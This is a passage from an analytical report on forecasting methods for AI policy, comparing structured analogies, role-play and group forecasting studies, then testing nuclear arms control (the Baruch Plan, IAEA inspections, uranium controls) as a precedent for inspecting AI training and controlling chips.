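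The range also leaves out chance. Even if everyone agreed on the cases and weighted them equally, three successes out of eight could easily come from a class whose usual rate is much higher or lower. If the eight were a fair and independent sample, and every rate was equally likely beforehand, there would be a 90% chance that the underlying rate lay between about 17% and 66%. Dropping one case at a time moved the unweighted share of successes only between 29% and 43%, which makes the evidence look firmer than it is.

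Neither range covers the possibility that AI differs from all eight cases in a way that matters. For example, if inspectors could not tell a permitted AI model from a forbidden one, the record of missile treaties would be little help, however carefully it was averaged. Anyone making a forecast has to use the four questions about differences to check for this before calculating.

A forecaster who needs a single figure from these cases could reasonably say about 25%. This is a little above the first weighted share, because a sample this small should not pull the estimate far down, and below the plain share, because the list probably leaves out failures. The figure rules out confident claims that inspected limits are nearly certain or practically impossible, but it is too rough to decide between 15% and 35%. New evidence about AI, such as a government offering to open its data centres to inspectors,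 should change the estimate. Forecasters should move away from the past rate only if they can point to evidence that their case is different, which is the condition Flyvbjerg sets for road planners.

### Why linked cases count for less

The treaties of 1987 and 1991 count as two successes but had much the same cause. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, was willing to accept foreign inspectors, and the later treaty built on inspection methods from the earlier one. If another leader had refused inspectors, both sets of talks might have failed. The plain share would then be 1/8, or 12.5%, and the weighted share 2/41, or about 5%.

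Billot and colleagues note that their approach assumes that each further observation adds information, even if it repeats an earlier one. A second success with the same cause adds some information because it shows that the first was not a fluke of one negotiation, but it is weak evidence of how often leaders like Gorbachev come to power. One simple remedy is to treat the two treaties as a single case with a rating of 3.5. The plain share then falls from 38% to 2/7, or 29%, and the weighted share from 22% to 5.5/37.5, or 15%. Biological and chemical weapons are also linked, because governments at first discussed them together. Merging that pair too raises the shares to 33% and 18%, respectively.

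Merging treats linked cases as if they were identical, which goes too far. Statisticians often use a formula for the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

equivalent independent cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between the outcomes, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. Nobody can measure r from eight sets of talks, but it is probably well above zero because most of the talks involved the same two rivals during the Cold War. If r is 0.3, the eight cases provide as much information as 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent ones. The range of 17% to 66% assumed eight independent cases, so the real uncertainty is wider. Adding another Soviet–American missile treaty would hardly narrow it. The forecaster would learn more from an agreement between different countries, in a different period and about a different technology,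 even if it looked less like AI.

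## Whether structured methods make forecasts more accurate

The estimate of about 25% for an AI treaty with inspections came from a procedure that other people can repeat and criticise, but the estimate could still be less accurate than an experienced diplomat's first guess. Only a few experiments have compared structured forecasts with *unaided judgement*, an expert's forecast made without a prescribed method.

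When Green and Armstrong searched for evidence on forecasting by analogy in 2004, they found very little. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) had asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take them. People were generally too optimistic, but those who first had to think of similar situations were less optimistic, and twice the proportion of them finished by the time they had predicted. McIntyre, Achabal and Miller (1993) had used similar past cases to predict sales during promotions. Their forecasts were no better than an expert buyer's, but they tested only two products.

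### Eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts. For each one, they emailed experts on conflict and forecasting a description of up to two pages and a list of three to six possible outcomes. Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed and rated similar cases, and a fixed rule turned their answers into a forecast.

In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) tested *simulated interaction* on the same eight conflicts. In this method, students play the people in the dispute and deal with each other as those people would, and their decision is the forecast. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

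| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Artists' occupation of a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Athletes' pay | 25 | 18 | 57 | 60 |
| Employee's grievance over her grade | 25 | 31 | 36 | 60 |
| Manufacturer's investment in new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 | 59 |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 50 | 75 |
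| Two countries' quarrel over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 | 62 |

Structured analogies were more accurate than unaided experts by an average of 14 percentage points, but the margin of error is large because there were only eight conflicts. The 95% range, calculated from the differences in the table, is about −2 to +30 points. In the published test, chance alone would produce an advantage this large about 4% of the time, counting only results that favour structured analogies. Counting equally large results in either direction raises the figure to almost 9%. Most of the advantage comes from two conflicts, the dam and the athletes' pay. Without them, structured analogies average 36% and unaided experts 31%.

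The comparison group is also a problem because Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. They asked some experts to use structured analogies, and when those experts couldn't think of any, they counted their 44 forecasts as "unaided". All the unaided forecasts for the dam and the telephone company came from such experts. The largest difference in the table, 92% against 50%, is therefore between people who could think of a similar dispute and people who could not, and the first group may have known more about disputes of that kind.

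The published counts allow a fairer comparison that leaves out those two conflicts and keeps everyone who received the structured-analogies instructions in that group, whether or not they thought of a case. On the remaining six conflicts, that group was right about 43% of the time, against 32% for the experts who received no instructions on method. The advantage falls only from 14 points to 11, so the regrouping does not explain it, although six conflicts are an even smaller sample than eight.

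### Which experts did best

Thinking of a single analogy barely improved accuracy. Experts who thought of one case were right 38% of the time, compared with 34% for those who thought of none and 56% for those who thought of two or more. Experts did best, at 60%, when they had at least two cases and either they or someone close to them had direct experience of the closest one. The other structured-analogies forecasts were right 39% of the time.

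The 60% comes from only 23 forecasts. Even if those were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 40% and 80%. The researchers also didn't control which experts had two cases and direct experience, and people who have lived through several similar disputes may forecast well by any method. To tell whether the method or the experience explains the accuracy, someone would have to compare these experts with equally experienced ones who used unaided judgement.

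General experience did not make forecasts more accurate. Experts who rated their own experience with similar conflicts highly made 16% fewer errors than guessing would, and were right about 40% of the time. Those who rated it lower made 31% fewer errors and were right about 50% of the time. Experts with five or more years in conflict management also did slightly worse than newer ones. An administrator therefore has some reason to favour people with first-hand knowledge of the closest case, but no reason to favour people who sound sure of their expertise.

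The fixed rule, which used the single most similar case, was right 46% of the time, compared with 42% for the experts' own final forecasts. When experts contradicted their own analogies, they were right in 25% of cases, and the rule would have been right in 45%. Another rule added up the similarity ratings for each outcome and chose the outcome with the highest total, much as the weighted share did for the AI treaty. It was right only 39% of the time. Eight conflicts are too few to rank the rules, but this result is a reason to doubt that including and weighting every case improves a forecast.

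### Why role-play did so well

Simulated interaction was more accurate than structured analogies in seven of the eight conflicts. Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected the forecasts to be, and their median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for student role-players. The game theorists were right 31% of the time, the same as students who used unaided judgement. The most common decision in the simulations was right for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer.

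Role-players probably forecast better because each side's best move depends on what the other side does. A person thinking alone has trouble following several rounds of offers and threats, while role-players experience them in order. Green wrote most of the lists of possible outcomes after the conflicts were over, and may have unintentionally given away the answers. But students and experts who read the same material did little better than chance, so it can't have given away much.

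Role-play suits questions about what a few identifiable parties will decide. Forecasters could use it for the AI treaty, with people playing American and Chinese negotiators, their generals and the companies their governments regulate. It would do little to predict whether AI will leave most people without paid work, because that depends on millions of decisions and on what the technology can do.

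### Two government schemes

Nikolopoulos and colleagues asked experts to forecast numbers instead of decisions. They invited 300 experts, and 55 took part. The experts forecast five results of the laptop subsidy and of a second scheme that trained parents in internet safety. Twenty used unaided judgement and twenty used semi-structured analogies, in which the experts make the final forecast themselves.

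Ten others used the *Delphi* method. They answered anonymously, saw the group's average and the reasons for its highest and lowest answers, and then answered again. The last five met for three hours, including dinner. They made individual forecasts from analogies, then shared their cases and agreed on a joint answer. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true figure.

| Question | True figure | Unaided | Semi-structured analogies | Delphi | Discussion group |
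|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who bought a laptop | 87% | 12 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Weeks until half of students took part | 3.5 | 214 | 146 | 111 | 71 |
| Parents who received training | 52% | 47 | 41 | 27 | 5 |
| Parents who gained a certificate | 31% | 56 | 44 | 36 | 36 |
| Parents who got subsidised broadband | 15% | 146 | 191 | 167 | 100 |
| Average | | 95 | 87 | 69 | 43 |
| Average without the question about weeks | | 65 | 72 | 59 | 36 |

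The average error was 8.4% lower with semi-structured analogies than with unaided judgement, 27% lower with Delphi and 54.4% lower with the discussion group. The 8.4% reduction depends entirely on the question about weeks. Without that question, the experts who used analogies did worse than those who used no method. The large unaided error on that question came mainly from the unaided group's less expert members, who were wrong by 12 weeks on average. The more expert members were wrong by only 2 weeks, while equally expert people who used analogies were wrong by 5.

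This was a weak test of analogies because the experts in that group recalled fewer than one case per scheme on average. Judging by the conflict study, the method is unlikely to help much when its users can barely think of one case.

The gains for the two group methods are larger, but they also partly reflect who was in the groups. In the first Delphi round, the ten experts had not yet seen any feedback, so they were using unaided judgement. Their average error was already about 76%, compared with 95% for the twenty experts in the unaided group. About three-quarters of the advantage credited to Delphi was therefore present before the experts received any feedback.

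All five members of the discussion group had high levels of expertise, whereas more than half of the unaided group did not. The discussion group's average error fell from about 64% for the individual forecasts members made before they talked to 43% for their joint forecasts. Discussion may well have helped, since pooling their cases gave them three or four per scheme. However, averaging several people's forecasts usually reduces the error even without discussion, and only one group held a discussion.

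Nikolopoulos and colleagues checked their results by repeating the comparison ten times, each time leaving out a random tenth of the experts. The same methods performed best every time. This suggests that the results don't depend on a few individuals, but it isn't evidence that they would hold for a third scheme.

The experts also gave ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the true figure. The true figure fell within 38% of the unaided experts' ranges and 36% of the ranges from experts who used semi-structured analogies. Listing past cases did not reduce this overconfidence. Anyone forecasting AI from precedents should therefore widen their initial range, probably by a lot.

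### One space mission

Litsiou and colleagues gave MBA students a disguised description of a European mission to another planet. The students forecast what share of its scientific objectives the mission achieved by choosing one of five bands, from 0–20% to 81–100%. Unaided students chose the right band 22.6% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. Students who used semi-structured analogies were right 27.3% of the time, and discussion groups were right 57.1% of the time.

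The paper describes the rise from 22.6% to 27.3% as an improvement of about 20%. Those percentages match 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44. The number of students who answered correctly may have stayed the same, and the percentage may have risen only because some of the original students missed the second session. The 57.1% figure matches four groups out of seven.

The same students also used all three methods in the same order, so they had more practice and more time with each successive method. They spent 5 minutes on the unaided forecast and 15 on the analogies, then met in groups for up to three hours with laptops and internet access. Everyone answered the other two questions, about water and photographs, correctly, so those questions couldn't show which method was more accurate. The study gives some reason to let people discuss a forecast, but almost no reason to prefer analogies.

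Discussion groups did well in both of these studies, but experts on conflict who consulted others did not do better than those who worked alone. They took longer (a median of 45 minutes instead of 30) and were right 42% of the time, compared with 44% for those who worked alone. The evidence doesn't settle whether experts should talk to each other. A sensible compromise is to collect their forecasts separately before any discussion, which preserves the benefit of independent answers.

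### Reference classes

Reference class forecasting starts with an advantage because its figures come from recorded results. Flyvbjerg's allowance of 32% for British road projects would have been enough for four out of five of the projects he studied. It is hard to test whether it is also enough for four out of five later projects, because a team with a larger budget may spend it, and overruns can become rarer just because budgets have grown.

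Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, who used similarity ratings to forecast film revenues, also studied private-equity investors. The investors expected higher returns from a deal they were working on than from past deals they considered similar, and many lowered their forecasts after making the comparison. This is evidence that considering past cases reduces optimism about one's own projects, as with the computer assignment, though a lower forecast isn't necessarily accurate. In the AI debate, the closest parallel is a developer estimating how long its own safety work will take. Someone forecasting a treaty between foreign governments may not have this optimism.

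### Training forecasters

The largest body of evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics, and most of the outcomes were known within about a year. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes four ways the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, improved on the simple average of the crowd. The team trained its forecasters, gave them incentives to think carefully in teams and prediction markets, grouped the best into elite teams, and refined the formulas that combined their answers.

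Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that the training, which took less than an hour, improved accuracy by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.49. An improvement of 10%, from 0.20 to 0.18, is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from about 55% to about 58%. That gain is modest, but well worth an hour of training.

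One part of the training taught people to use *comparison classes*, another name for reference classes. Trained forecasters recorded which parts of the training they had used for each prediction. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, using comparison classes was associated with greater accuracy, while using post-mortem analysis, another part of the training, was associated with lower accuracy.

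This is encouraging, but forecasters could choose when to use each part. They probably used comparison classes most on questions with many similar past events, such as elections, and those questions may be easier to forecast by any method. Chang and colleagues accept that the effect of each part still needs to be isolated. Researchers could test this cleanly by teaching comparison classes to a random half of the forecasters and something else to the rest.

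The tournaments are some evidence against Khong's doubt that training can improve how people reason about foreign affairs, but the volunteers, unlike the officials he studied, had no policy to defend.

### Structured techniques in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have used checklists and other structured techniques for years without much evidence that they work. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that these techniques had received little systematic evaluation.

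Researchers have tested one of the best-known structured methods, the *analysis of competing hypotheses*. Analysts list the possible explanations, mark how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same cohort who had not. The untrained analysts were slightly more accurate. Dhami (2019) describes an experiment that randomly assigned fifty analysts to use the method or not. The evidence that the method reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent.

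These techniques are not the same as forecasting by analogy, and the analysts were judging evidence they already had. But the results show that a method can look rigorous, and even have official approval, without making people more accurate. In the first of these studies, Mandel and colleagues did reduce the error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts.

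Combining answers also helped the Good Judgment Project. In role-play, single simulations were accurate 62% of the time, while combined simulations correctly predicted seven out of eight conflicts. The case for combining several independent forecasts is stronger than the case for any particular method of forecasting.

In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose adding numerical probabilities and carefully worded questions to the techniques that analysts already use. The proposal is sensible, partly because it would produce the records needed to test those techniques. The paper is an argument about good practice and offers no new evidence that the combination is more accurate.

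### What carries over to AI

The three main studies of analogies cover sixteen questions about eleven events. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos had a role in all three. He was one of the experts in the conflict study, led the study of government schemes and co-wrote the one on the space mission. Litsiou and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Armstrong and Green, who devised the method. The review pooled ten comparisons from three studies and found that structured analogies reduced error by an average of 40%, but the reduction in Armstrong and Green's own eight conflicts was only 21%. None of this suggests that anyone did anything wrong, but the method needs to succeed in tests by researchers who have no stake in the result.

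The questions were also much easier to define than those about advanced AI. The experts received an accurate account of who was involved and a short list of possible outcomes that included something close to the right answer. A forecaster in 2026 who asks how AI will affect the balance of power in 2050 doesn't know which companies or governments will matter, or what the systems will be able to do. The forecaster's list may therefore omit the true outcome, in which case every method of choosing from it will fail.

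These methods are almost untested on long-term forecasts. *Long-Term Economic Forecasting with Structured Analogies and Interaction Groups* (Alghassab, Nikolopoulos and colleagues, 2019) applied them to Saudi Arabia's plans to depend less on oil, but says that evaluating accuracy was not the aim. The best results in the conflict study came from people with direct experience of the closest case. Some former diplomats have direct experience of arms control, but nobody alive experienced the spread of electricity in the 1890s.

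So it would be wrong to say that structured analogies make a forecast about AI "46% accurate", or 50% better than a guess. But a few practices probably carry over to AI forecasts. People should look for at least two cases, preferably ones a panel member knows well. They should follow a rule they chose in advance, or at least explain any departure from it, and combine forecasts that several people made separately. If the question is how a few governments or companies will deal with each other, they should also try role-play.

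Experts who worked alone on structured analogies took a median of 30 minutes. The usual alternative is unaided judgment, and experts who relied on it did hardly better than chance, so a structured method can be worth half an hour even without strong evidence behind it. However, readers may trust the result more because it came from a procedure. A government that would ignore a diplomat's hunch of 25% might base a policy on the same figure if it were presented as the result of a structured method.

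### A test that would settle more

A better experiment would need more questions. More forecasts on the same eight conflicts would add little, because the advantage of structured analogies varied widely between conflicts, with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. If the true average advantage is 7 points, half of what Green and Armstrong found, and it varies as much between questions, an experiment would need about 60 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Collecting 12 forecasts per question for each of two methods would require 1,440 forecasts, or ten from each of 144 experts.

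The organisers should assign experts to methods at random and keep them in their assigned groups even if they can't think of any cases. The unaided group should spend as long on each question as the others, perhaps writing out their reasons, so that extra effort can't explain the result. All the experts should give probabilities rather than choose from a list, so that the organisers can detect overconfidence. Someone with no stake in any of the methods should write the questions before the outcomes are known, and the organisers should publish their scoring rule at the same time.

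About half the questions could be about AI over the next one to three years, such as whether two governments will agree to inspect each other's data centres or whether employment in a profession will fall by a tenth. These would show whether the method works in this field, but not whether it works for forecasts that look decades ahead.

To test long-range forecasts, the organisers could use little-remembered government decisions about technologies from the 1950s and 1960s. They could give experts only what officials knew at the time and ask what had happened five years and twenty years later. The experts would have to say whether they recognised the case, as in the conflict study, and could use only precedents from before the decision. Language models could not be used as forecasters because their training data may include the outcomes. If structured analogies helped with the five-year questions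 but not the twenty-year ones, forecasters would have little reason to use them for the distant future of AI.

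## Checking nuclear arms control as a precedent for controlling AI

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons when they discuss how to control it are usually making one of three claims:

- A rival will reject any scheme of international control that keeps the leading country ahead.
- An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, could inspect AI.
- Governments can control who builds advanced AI by controlling chips, as they control who builds bombs by controlling uranium.

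Each claim draws on a different part of nuclear history, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. The claim about rivals is a warning, but the claims about inspectors and chips are proposals for governments to copy a policy. Copying a policy requires the two cases to be more alike than most of the uses on Hatz's list do.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the State Department asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer how the world could control atomic energy. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants thought that inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted a United Nations authority to own all uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

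Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present this plan to the United Nations, made important changes to it. Under his version, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have collected the information and then walked away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

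A few days after Baruch presented his plan in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months and keep their vetoes. This was just as one-sided, since only the United States had any weapons to destroy. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

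RAND's *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (Boudreaux et al., 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. According to Hatz, it predicts that rivals will react the same way to AI proposals that lock in one country's advantage. A country that thinks it can catch up loses more by accepting a freeze than by refusing one.

But the plan had several other reasons to fail. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building a bomb, he did not want foreign inspectors, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. If that is right, even a perfectly fair plan would have failed, and we can't tell from this case how much the unfairness mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". They also warn that this is only one case,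 and that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

Readers can therefore take whichever lesson suits them. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the Baruch Plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and suggests making that step easier. Someone who opposes an AI treaty can blame Stalin and conclude that better drafting would not have helped. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a LessWrong post about whether to pause AI, is more candid, since its author admits being unsure which lessons matter most.

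Cases in which countries accepted a lower position are a better test than more argument about 1946. In 1922 Japan agreed by treaty to keep its battleship fleet at three-fifths the size of the American and British fleets. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, and Japan avoided a race it could not afford. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and barred every other member from getting them, yet nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think this treaty became possible only when the superpowers could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

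So countries do sometimes accept a rival's lead in return for something they value more than the chance of catching up. The claim needs that qualification before anyone applies it to AI.

China's position today also differs from the Soviet Union's in 1946, because China already has advanced AI companies and no country has a monopoly on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think equal power would have made a balanced bargain easier to find in 1946, so this difference makes agreement on AI somewhat more likely. However, extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas nobody can see a point at which better AI would stop being useful. A country could therefore lose more by agreeing to stay behind in AI than in nuclear weapons, which strengthens the warning.

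The warning is most useful to people who draft treaties, because they can choose the order of the steps. Suppose a treaty required China to open its data centres in the first year but did not limit American companies until the third. China would have the same reason to refuse as the Soviet Union had. The Baruch Plan is good evidence that such an order can make a proposal unacceptable, but it is almost no evidence that a fairer order would be enough to secure agreement.

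### Whether Hiroshima produced agreement

Critics of the nuclear analogy often point out that AI has had no Hiroshima. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, say that nuclear governance was a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that policymakers will act on AI without a similar catastrophe. But the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, considers it "too simple" to say that the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

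The dates support her claim. The first attempt at international control failed sixteen months after Hiroshima, and the IAEA was founded twelve years after the bombing. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, about 25 years after nuclear weapons appeared. Meanwhile, the world's stock of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

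Fear was only one of the reasons for creating the IAEA. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology and limit the spread of weapons. According to Röhrlich, Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military uses.

Hiroshima made officials willing to discuss ideas that would normally have sounded naive, such as having the United Nations own the world's uranium, but the American and Soviet governments still did not trust each other. An AI disaster might likewise produce bold proposals and no treaty. It is harder to tell from nuclear history whether a treaty needs a disaster first, because every nuclear treaty came after Hiroshima. But the 1972 ban on biological weapons followed no comparable catastrophe, so a disaster is not always necessary.

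### Whether inspectors could check AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains how IAEA inspections work. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit those sites, measure the material, check the layout of the buildings, and use surveillance equipment. If 100 kilograms of uranium went into a plant and inspectors can account for only 90, someone has to explain the difference. To find sites that a country has not declared, the agency uses its own limited information and tips from national intelligence services.

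For a long time the agency focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. Baker finds no known major failure of the system in its strongest form. This is encouraging, but the record leaves out any secret plants that haven't been found. There were also only a few known attempts to cheat. If there were three and inspectors caught all of them, Laplace's correction puts the chance of catching the next one at 80%.

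Inspection works when cheating requires something physical that is hard to hide and easy to measure, and this is where AI differs most from nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, which is about 5% in fuel for most power reactors and about 90% in weapons material. Fujimoto and Benz observe that other experts can check nuclear inspectors' measurements against objective standards, while no comparable method can detect that an AI system will do harm before it does. Nobody can determine how dangerous an AI model is by examining the file that contains it.

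Klyman and Piliero make the related objection that nuclear technology has a sharp line between peaceful and military use and AI does not. The same AI model might help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent. This difference is real, but smaller than the objection implies. Röhrlich notes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay, and that governments had to negotiate it. Governments could try to negotiate a line for AI too, although they would have no measure as convenient as the percentage to which uranium is enriched.

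A third common objection is that companies build AI, whereas governments built the bomb. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. This difference hardly affects inspection, since the IAEA already inspects privately owned power stations and chemical weapons inspectors visit commercial chemical plants.

Baker's answer to the measurement problem is to inspect the chips and leave the models alone. The proposal covers only training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. It builds on a method that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described in 2023:

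1. The chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps enough information to show how it trained that model.
3. Inspectors take a sample of chips and check that the saved records match the developer's account.
4. Governments track who owns the chips, so that nobody can train a model on an undeclared set.

Baker then argues that, with preparation, each likely difficulty would be no worse than one that governments overcame in nuclear arms control. Chip owners would worry about spies, but nearly every country has disclosed where its nuclear power facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. Baker roughly calculates that AI inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones, or less. Governments could also start with a weak system and extend it, just as the superpowers inspected each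 other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

This is a strong argument against people who say that inspecting AI is impossible, but Baker assesses each difficulty separately, calling it manageable if *some* nuclear inspection system succeeded despite one at least as great. Different systems may have overcome different difficulties, and an AI agency would face all of them together. If secrecy, cost and the lack of precedents each had an independent 80% chance of being manageable, the chance that all three were manageable would be only 51%. The method also depends on tamper-resistant technology that someone still has to develop and that rival governments would have to trust.

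Efforts to control biological weapons are a discouraging precedent. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would endanger commercial and defence secrets without catching violators. AI companies could make the same argument against inspections, though large data centres are easier to find and count than small laboratories.

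The IAEA may be the wrong nuclear precedent for the United States and China, because it mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other are a closer match. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk and X-rayed some of the missile canisters that left it. The X-rays could distinguish a permitted missile from a banned one with a similar stage. But telling a permitted training run from a forbidden one that uses the same chips and the same amount of electricity takes something like Shavit's records.

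Nuclear history therefore supports the idea that rivals might let inspectors count chips and check large training runs, but not the idea that an inspector could certify a model as safe. The estimate of about 25% for an inspected treaty depends on governments finding limits that inspectors can check. A trial in which engineers from two rival countries tried and failed to get around each other's chip records would be a reason to raise that estimate.

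### Whether governments can control chips as they control uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. A nuclear bomb needs a certain amount of uranium or plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's working figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Even excellent physicists can't build a uranium bomb without enough enriched uranium. Making it takes a large, specialised plant, so governments can watch for these plants and restrict the equipment they use.

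Advanced chips are also physical objects that few companies can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Large data centres are also hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training a model to enriching uranium and shows a 960-megawatt data centre campus beside the nuclear power station that supplies it.

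Uranium controls have a mixed history, and people who cite them as a precedent for controlling AI usually leave out the failure. In the 1940s the United States secretly tried to monopolise the world's high-grade uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use its own low-grade ore, but it tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima.

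Controls worked better later, when both superpowers wanted to stop smaller countries from getting the bomb. President Kennedy feared there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s (Vermeer 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). Only ten countries have ever built the bomb, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* cites an American forecast that named eight countries as likely to acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did. Supply controls were only one reason, since American protection also made a bomb less necessary for some of those last four.

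American controls on chip exports to China look more like Groves's attempted monopoly than like the later nuclear controls. China is a great power with its own chip industry, and it has not agreed to the restrictions.

Training a model does not use up the chip, so in that respect a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself. But a chip's owner can rent it to someone on another continent, whereas nobody can enrich uranium over the internet. Chinese AI companies got around American export controls by using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Policy can therefore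 reduce this difference between chips and centrifuges, though the government now has to know who is using a chip as well as where it is.

According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if the rule cuts off this access completely. That would seriously delay the company but not stop it.

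*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) supports governing AI through chips. Hatz reports that the paper still accepts two further differences: chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and once a developer has released a model, controls on the chips that trained it come too late. Hatz says the paper therefore borrows the logic of controlling a scarce input and does not rely on a close match with uranium.

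The difference that most weakens the analogy is that developers need less and less computing power to reach a given level of capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* rests its case on computing power being the dominant factor in AI performance. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set 10^26 training operations as its general threshold for reporting large models to the government. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train, so the threshold would have missed them.

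*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 4.6 × 10^23 in three years, less than half a percent of the original amount. Better bomb designs also reduced the uranium needed, but by far less. Regulators can keep lowering a compute threshold, but each time they must watch many more chips and buyers.

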